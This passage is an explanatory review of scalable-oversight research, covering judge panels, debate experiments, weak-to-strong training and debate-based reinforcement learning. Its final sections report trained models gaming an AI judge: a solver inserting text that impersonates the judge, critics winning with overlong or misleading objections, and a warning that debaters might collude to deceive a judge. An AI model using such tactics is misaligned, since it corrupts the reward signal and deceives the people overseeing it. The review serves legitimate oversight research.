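Small models are closer to the weak supervisors that a pool is meant to improve. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, then decided whether the solution was right. The questions came from eight datasets covering mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts.

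Phi-4, the best single judge, was right 89.55% of the time. The ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best panel's improvement of 0.06 percentage points over Phi-4 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.12 points in a single judge's score, and running three judges takes roughly three times as much computation.

Laddha and colleagues also let judges argue with one another, which they don't do in debate. Three judges each gave a verdict, then had up to five rounds to criticise one another's reasoning and change their minds. If they never all agreed, the majority decided.

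| Group | Accuracy after discussion | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04 | 87.81 |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92 | 87.61 |
| Best group of different models | 84.52 | 87.81 |

Every group did worse than its strongest member. The researchers suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident judge can talk the others into its mistake. Their result covers one set of discussion rules, and the judges were given the correct answer. Supervisors of a superhuman model wouldn't have that answer, and their discussions might be more useful or more misleading.

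*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studied discussion without an answer key. It used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Numerical estimates should suit pooling well, because one that is too high can cancel one that is too low. The researchers had 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answer each of 529 questions about 350 times per model.

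A model's repeated answers to a question were nearly always wrong in the same direction. For the median model, 91% of the variation in error came from the question and 9% from differences between its answers to that question. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

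All 15 models also erred in the same direction, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. After the researchers removed this tendency, the models' errors on individual questions were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than those models' own teams had on average, but none of 4,928 combinations was significantly better than the most accurate model's own team.

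In the next test, teams of five copies of the same model saw one another's estimates and revised their own twice. The spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but the error that all of a model's answers share hardly changed. The teams became slightly more accurate, but copies that revised their answers alone improved by about as much. Because of a software fault, some models saw misread numbers from their teammates. Leaving out the affected teams didn't change the results for these teams of copies, but it did change the result for teams of different models, so Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about mixed teams.

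### Cases where pooling weak judges helped

Pooling has worked better in some tests with weaker judges. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate 631 opening debate speeches from 1 to 5. They compared each model's ranking with the average rating from 15 people. Combining three of the weaker judges (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) improved agreement with people by about 5 points, while combining the stronger judges had no effect.

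This could be because weaker models' errors overlap less, though Sternlicht and colleagues didn't measure the overlap. The rating scale could also explain it. A single judge has only five scores for hundreds of speeches, so many speeches tie. If the pool averages its members' scores, it can break some of those ties, which could improve the ranking even if the judges' errors were strongly correlated.

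Two earlier studies also support pooling weak models. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite work by Chuang and colleagues (2025), who took the median of 30 estimates from one model and found large gains for weak models but none for the strongest. Kohli discusses a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges. According to Kohli, that study compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best judge.

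The figure of two effective votes may not apply to weak supervisors in general. Most of the panels consisted of capable models, and even the small judges in Laddha and colleagues' panels were right almost 90% of the time because they could check solutions against the correct answer. A pool of much weaker models might gain more from pooling, unless the majority is wrong on too many questions.

### Similarity and what a student gains

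A panel that judges no better than its best member may still be a better teacher if the student filters out more of the panel's errors than of that member's, as in Li and Cai's examples. The panel studies didn't train students on the panels' verdicts, so they can't show whether this would happen.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examines whether a supervisor's similarity to its student predicts how much the student improves with training, though with only one supervisor at a time. The researchers paired four weak models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion. They measured the similarity of each pair before training, and ran all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments.

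Students improved more when their supervisors were less similar to them (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Part of this correlation arises because a supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student both differs more from it and can improve it more. Controlling for this accuracy gap reduced the correlation to −0.35, which means similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

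On average, the students answered 75.1% of questions correctly before training and 82.5% afterwards. Their supervisors scored 79.2%, and students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. The researchers looked separately at the questions that either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both.

| Who was right | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|
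| Only the student trained on correct labels | 71.9% |
| Only the weak supervisor | 42.2% |

The first row shows that students overrode many of their supervisors' mistakes. The researchers attribute the correct answers in the second row to knowledge the student gained from its supervisor, since training on correct labels hadn't produced them. Some may be due to chance, because another student trained on correct labels would probably get a few of those questions right.

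If a student could always use whichever of the two models was right, it would score 89.2%, 2.9 points above the usual strong ceiling. A pool of supervisors with different knowledge might raise that limit further, but the experiment didn't test one. The experiment also doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the improvement, because researchers don't yet have a way to make a supervisor less similar to its student without changing the supervisor's capability.

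## Experiments in which a weak judge hears strong debaters

A panel of weak judges can only combine its members' existing knowledge, whereas debate gives a judge access to a stronger model's knowledge. Researchers have tested whether this makes judges more accurate by having them decide questions with known answers, with and without a debate. These experiments don't train a student model on the verdicts, so they measure the quality of the training signal but not its effect on a model.

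Early results looked very good for debate, but they relied on judges who couldn't see the evidence and consultants who often had to defend a wrong answer. Later experiments removed both handicaps and found that debate helps some judges a lot and others not at all.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the full story debated for three rounds, each defending the answer it was assigned. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half of the time, and the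 judge could ask it questions.

The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The whole story | 92.5 | about 89 |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study with the same kind of questions. Khan and colleagues expected their own selection of questions to be somewhat easier for people who could read the story.

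Training a model on a judge's approval would make it more persuasive, so the researchers also tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. They had models write several arguments for each turn and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this selection made judges more accurate because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent. With consultants, it made judges less accurate because it mainly improved the case for wrong answers.

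### Why this setup favours debate

Debate has a large advantage over consultancy when the judge can't see the evidence. A consultant with the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and the judge doesn't know what to ask for. Khan and colleagues found that such omissions were the most common reason for human judges' mistakes in consultancy. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing passage. The judge can trust the quotation because software has checked it.

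The gain may therefore come more from finding evidence than from arguing about it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that judges in the earlier study did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A superhuman model may also surpass its supervisor in reasoning, where there is no text to quote.

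Debate's other advantage over consultancy comes from forcing consultants to argue for wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half of the time, the judge is right on 60% of questions. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the same judge is right on about 80%, even though it is no better at spotting mistakes. Debate also forces one model to defend a wrong answer, but the judge always hears the case for the correct one as well.

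Researchers assign answers this way to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones and a model learns to argue for either. But Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because it assigns answers this way, and they recommend comparing debate with a judge who answers alone.

### Smaller gains when the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged. All these models are now several generations old.

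Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without seeing the article on tasks that had one. It leaves out the image task, where the difference was not significant.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
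| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped these two judges little or not at all on tasks where nothing was hidden from them. Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the article.

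The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the strong model argue for the answer it believes. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own choice. In open debate, one debater defends its own choice and the other must argue against it. In these versions, debate no longer led in overall accuracy, and consultancy was more accurate on the hidden-article tasks. Judges noticed the strong model's wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

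That difference matters more for training than overall accuracy does. A judge can score well by nearly always believing the strong model, because the model is usually right, but training on those verdicts would reward the model's mistakes too.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues designed a debate without hidden evidence or forced positions.

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
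2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, states whether it agrees that the solution is correct.
3. The proposer and the critic each make two speeches. They write each round's speeches at the same time, so neither can see the other's until the next round.
4. A weaker judge, who sees the problem and the solution throughout, decides whether the solution is correct.

The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, and the solver must produce the exact output for a new grid.

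They score the judge's verdicts by macro-F1. For each kind of solution, correct or incorrect, F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the F1 score for incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one it rejects, and a miss is an incorrect one it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, and it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them, the judge is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

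The table multiplies macro-F1 by 100. The numbers in brackets after the models show how many problems each solves alone, in per cent.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate (95% interval) | Wrong solutions approved, as % of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0 → 8.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3 → 8.3 |
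| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7 → 18.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | Qwen3-4B (52.0) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3 → 14.9 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and made no measurable difference to the other two. For the three judges it helped, false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while the share of correct solutions wrongly rejected hardly changed. The Qwen3.5-35B judge approved roughly 61% of the wrong programs with consultancy and 33% with debate.

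### When a critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, for a critic to be useful, it must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check its claims.

To test the critic's advantage, they compared its macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs where debate helped, and after hearing it, those judges scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with Qwen3-4B as judge, it was only 0.7 points better. These two judges therefore had almost nothing to gain by adopting the critic's opinion.

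The results depended on whether the critic could assess solutions better than the judge already could. Debate's supporters often argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and this was true of all the strong models, which solved 60% to 74% of problems but correctly assessed 76% to 91% of solutions. This difference did not predict the results, because it also appeared in the two pairs that gained nothing.

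Further tests with the Qwen3.5-122B debaters support this explanation. The researchers kept the same debates and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. They also tried a simpler prompt for each judge. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a concrete failure. The table again shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
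|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

A stronger judge or a simpler prompt improved the verdicts made without a critic but barely changed scores with debate, so the gain from debate shrank. About half of the original 14-point gain for the 35B judge thus came from a prompt that had lowered the baseline score, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the ARC-AGI-2 experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains might also shrink.

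### Checking a critic's claims

To study the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Strong model and judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 99 | 98 | 97 |
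| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 88 | 91 | 100 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 82 | 31 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67 | 53 | 25 |

The judges that gained from debate kept checking after hearing a critic. The other two checked much less and mostly summarised what the debaters said. No person verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss easily.

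In one problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of numbered points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that are too small to be possible. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the program through the problem's examples and one trivial case, all of which worked, and approved it. In the run with a critic, the critic pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least 5. The judge confirmed this, made up its own test, and found that the program returned a tree with the wrong total.

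In the other debate, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct answer was 1. The critic named this input, but the gpt-oss-20B judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

Checking can't help if the critic misses the mistake. The critic is a copy of the proposer, and by the published counts it endorsed about 22% of the wrong solutions in the Gemini pair, 27% in the larger Qwen pair and 51% in the Opus pair. After debate, the judges in the same pairs approved about 22%, 33% and 47% of wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues don't report how often judge and critic missed the same ones, but the similar rates suggest that many of the remaining false approvals are errors that the strong model makes both as proposer and as critic.

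### Why one critique was enough

Rebuttals did not make the judges more accurate. When the researchers showed them only the solution and the critic's opening, the three judges that had benefited from debate gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Qwen3.5-122B debaters, this shorter version cost about a third as much to run. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but this didn't improve its accuracy.

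In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. In theory, later rounds are essential because they narrow the dispute to a step the judge can check. Either these problems were simple enough for one objection to settle them, or models that haven't trained for debate don't use the later rounds well. Rebuttals could still help in training, which these experiments didn't test.

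The critic helped because it was a second model assessing the same solution, not because it added text or computation. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues instead gave judges two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by a non-significant 2.1 points for the 35B judge and fell by 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

### Five pairs and checkable problems

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition matters without the other. The conditions may also reflect general ability, since the successful pairs included the most capable models. The two null results don't rule out a small benefit, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 points for the smaller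 Qwen pair.

Before relying on debate, a developer could test for the conditions by measuring whether the critic beats the judge on a small labelled sample. As with trust functions, this needs problems with known answers, so a developer of superhuman models would have to assume that the result holds for problems that people can't check.

All the problems had exact answers, and a judge could often settle a dispute by working through a single example. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also expose hidden assumptions in research plans or inconsistencies in long texts, but they haven't tested this. Their attempts to use other tasks show that the results depend heavily on the accuracy of the answer key. In an earlier experiment they ran on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the false approval rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced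 the difference to faulty tasks. In one, the instructions implied a list of ten dates but the test required nine, so judges approved reasonable programs that then failed the test. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

None of these experiments used debaters that were trying to subvert the process. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other. This would be easy if the critic were free to agree, since it could endorse the proposer's false answer.

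### Human judges and model judges

Model judges stand in for people, but a recent experiment suggests that the two respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, and neither had any text that the judge couldn't see. Each person chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterward. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

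Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In another group, whose members later discussed the question together, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results are encouraging because nothing was hidden, but they don't establish how much better debate is than consultancy. The consultants had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong. The debate group also started 10 points lower, and the reported percentages imply only about 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people answered more than 40% of questions wrong, so their judgments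 would be a very noisy training signal.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. The table shows the percentage accuracy of people and of six of the models, which received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
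| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

One possible reason is that the larger models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to teach them. People knew much less, so they had more to gain. Gemma also had a lot to learn, but it did no better than chance, perhaps because it couldn't tell which arguments were sound. Both explanations fit the conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose, although Carro and colleagues didn't measure whether the judges checked the arguments.

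Pooling added to the benefit for people. When the researchers combined the verdicts of small groups and gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven models. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, a judge who was the only one with the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The researchers had instructed these models to hold true or false beliefs, so real disagreements between models might go differently.

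Models and people can also differ in how they rate arguments. Sternlicht and colleagues found that strong models ranked debate speeches from different sources in much the same order as people did, but gave far lower scores to those written by machines. On a five-point scale, Qwen-2.5-72B rated speeches by GPT-2 almost two points lower than people did. These ratings measure a speech's quality, not its truth. Still, a debater trained against a model judge could learn to produce arguments that the model rates highly but that might work less well on the people it is meant to represent.

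## Training experiments that use debate to improve the reward or the labels

Better verdicts are useful only if a model trained on them also improves. Researchers have tested whether it does in two ways. Some use debates to help weak supervisors write labels, then train a student model on them. Others use the judge's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is a harder test because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

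### Weak supervisors that read debates

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) combined debate, pooling and weak-to-strong training. The weak supervisors were copies of Qwen-7B, and Qwen-14B was both the debater and the student.

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate whether an answer is correct, with sides assigned at random. One makes its case, the other argues the opposite and criticises the first, and the first replies.
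2. The researchers add the transcript to the question and fine-tune Qwen-7B on these longer inputs with correct labels. They train four supervisors this way, each on a different set of debates.
3. The four supervisors label new examples, and the average of their predictions becomes the weak label.
4. Another copy of Qwen-14B trains on the weak labels.

These supervisors learn from correct labels how much to trust a transcript, unlike the judges in most debate experiments. The researchers tested the method on four datasets, each converted to a two-way classification task: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) and people's preferences between chatbot answers (AnthropicHH). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets.

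| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, plain weak labels | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Student, labels from the debate pool | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The debate pool gave the best student on every dataset and also beat the confidence term from the 2023 experiments. It added 0.6 to 1.1 points over plain weak labels. The weak score and the ceiling are only 2 to 3.9 points apart, so small gains produce a high PGR.

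AnthropicHH is the dataset closest to RLHF, but unfortunately its result is close to meaningless. Its PGR of 0.70 represents 1.4 points, on a task where guessing should score about 50%. Even the model trained on correct labels reached only 50.8%, so there was almost no ability to recover. On a test of 5,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points, as large as the gain over plain labels.

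The other three results are more convincing together than separately. Sang and colleagues used 2,000 test examples for SciQ, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Comparing two students on the same examples removes some of that noise, but a gain of 1.1 points is still modest. Sang and colleagues also note that their strong model was only twice the size of the weak one.

### Debate, pooling or extra knowledge

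Further tests by Hao Lang and colleagues show which parts of the method matter. The table gives the student's accuracy after training on labels from different supervisors.

| Supervisors | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, without debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| One, with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Four that read the same debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
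| Four that read different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Consultancy instead of debate | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making instead of debate | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |

Letting a single supervisor read a debate added at most 0.2 points. Four supervisors that read the same debates and differed only in training seed were hardly better than one. Most of the gain appeared when the four read different debates. This fits the theory of pooling, since supervisors that read the same text probably make many of the same mistakes.

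The labels may have improved because the four debates gave the pool four samples of Qwen-14B's knowledge to average over, rather than because the debaters opposed each other. The researchers could have tested this with a pool whose members each read a different neutral explanation by Qwen-14B, but they didn't.

Consultancy and market-making, the two alternatives to debate, don't settle the question, because both often present a one-sided case for a wrong answer. The consultants had to defend randomly assigned answers. In market-making, the strong model argued against whichever answer the weak supervisor first chose. On SciQ the supervisor's first choice was right 90% of the time, so the strong model would usually have argued for a wrong answer. Both methods also used one turn, while debate used three. If they had only one supervisor each, the fair comparison on SciQ is with the student trained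 using a single debate supervisor, which leads by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Debates of more than three turns lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to Qwen-14B's difficulty with long transcripts. Performance jumped when the pool grew from three supervisors to four, then stayed about the same with five and six. The first few members of a pool usually add the most when averaging, so the sudden gain from the fourth may be partly due to chance.

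These scores all measure the student models, so they don't show whether debate made the labels more accurate or made the remaining mistakes harder to learn. Either change could improve a student.

### A trial in which debate made the labels worse

Sang and colleagues compared debate with neutral help on SciQ. The weak supervisor was a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and Qwen-7B was both the helper and the student. In the neutral test, the helper wrote background knowledge about each question. In the debate test, two copies of the helper argued for and against an answer and revised their explanations over three rounds. The supervisor read the latest explanations and labelled the answer.

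| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |

Background knowledge improved the labels by 7.3 points and the student by 2.2. Debate made both slightly worse, although later rounds reversed part of the loss. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. The supervisor rejected this answer when given only the question, but accepted it after a debate, even though the opposing side correctly mentioned carbon.

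The researchers suggest that the debaters followed instructions poorly, that long arguments confused such a small supervisor, and that debate may not suit factual questions. The last explanation is doubtful because Hao Lang's team had some success on the same dataset. Their supervisors were larger and had trained on transcripts with correct labels, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

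The trial shows that a supervisor can benefit from a strong model's knowledge without debate, but it doesn't show that neutral help is safer than debate. A deceptive helper could write false background information, and there would be no opposing debater to challenge it.

### Training on a judge's reasons

The judge's reasoning in a debate can serve as training data, as well as its verdict. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters answered questions about images. When two of them disagreed, each defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge had 32 billion parameters but couldn't see the image, so it relied on the models' descriptions and arguments. The researchers then trained vision-language models to reproduce the judge's reasoning, without any ground-truth labels.

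They tested each trained model on a dataset that they had left out of its training. The table gives average accuracy over three datasets.

| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

Part of the gain may come from imitating a larger model's way of reasoning, especially for LLaVA-1.5, which reasoned poorly to begin with. But the same judge also wrote the reasons in consultancy, which supplied about twice as many training examples and helped less, so the content of the debates seems to have mattered. Most consultants persuaded the judge much more often than they were right, while a debater's chance of winning roughly matched its accuracy.

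Debate also gave the judge answers and image descriptions from two models, whereas consultancy gave it those from only one. As in the experiments with pools, this extra knowledge could explain some of the difference. The judge was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't see the images, so the result doesn't show that a less capable reasoner could supervise them.

### Debate in reinforcement learning

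Researchers trained language models to win debates before they had shown that this improves the models' own answers. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found an improvement when models practised against copies of themselves. The debaters argued for assigned answers about a text, so the experiment tested how well they helped a judge choose, not whether they became more likely to answer correctly themselves.

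Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the second effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judges answers and its verdicts become the reward. The strong model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems as tasks and used the known answers only to measure progress.

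They compared three protocols.

- **One speaker:** a solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **Added critic:** a critic sees the solution and argues against it before the judge decides.
- **Added rebuttal:** the solver replies to the critic before the judge decides.

One model plays both the solver and the critic, and learns from both roles. The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. After training, users would see only the solver's first answer.

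The solver's reward alone can't reveal whether training is working, because it also rises when the solver learns to fool the judge. The researchers therefore measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong ones it approves and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are independent of whether the solutions are correct scores 0.

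Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If the solver learns to write more persuasively without solving more problems, the judge might approve 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The approval rate would rise from 75% to 93%, but the MCC would fall to 0.33.

With one speaker, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell, and true accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

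Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with one speaker, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Adding the critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between one-speaker training and training on correct answers. The usual PGR, which is instead measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%, rises from 0.56 with one speaker to 0.76 with a critic.

The critic helps more than the 2-point difference at the peak suggests, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop one-speaker training.

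The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers combined three one-speaker runs, four debate runs with different prompts or word limits, and a single run with correct answers. They acknowledge that their estimate of a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak is too confident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only about half of each training batch taught the solver. Slower learning might have delayed the solver's tricks, so some of the apparent stability could come from these settings rather than from the critic.

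The solver's behaviour does suggest that the critic mattered. When the solver was the only speaker, it learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to impersonate the judge.

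### Critics that learn to fool the judge

The critic also has an incentive to mislead the judge. In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50–150 words. This kept the game balanced but could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

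Even the limited critics became less honest. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained it to attack them anyway. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others complained about harmless ambiguities or relied on bold type and capital letters.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider dishonest critiques acceptable if they make the solver's first answer more accurate, because developers would discard the critic after training. This is reasonable only while the judge can tell valid objections from false ones. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They think their own results differ because they used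 harder problems and more capable models.

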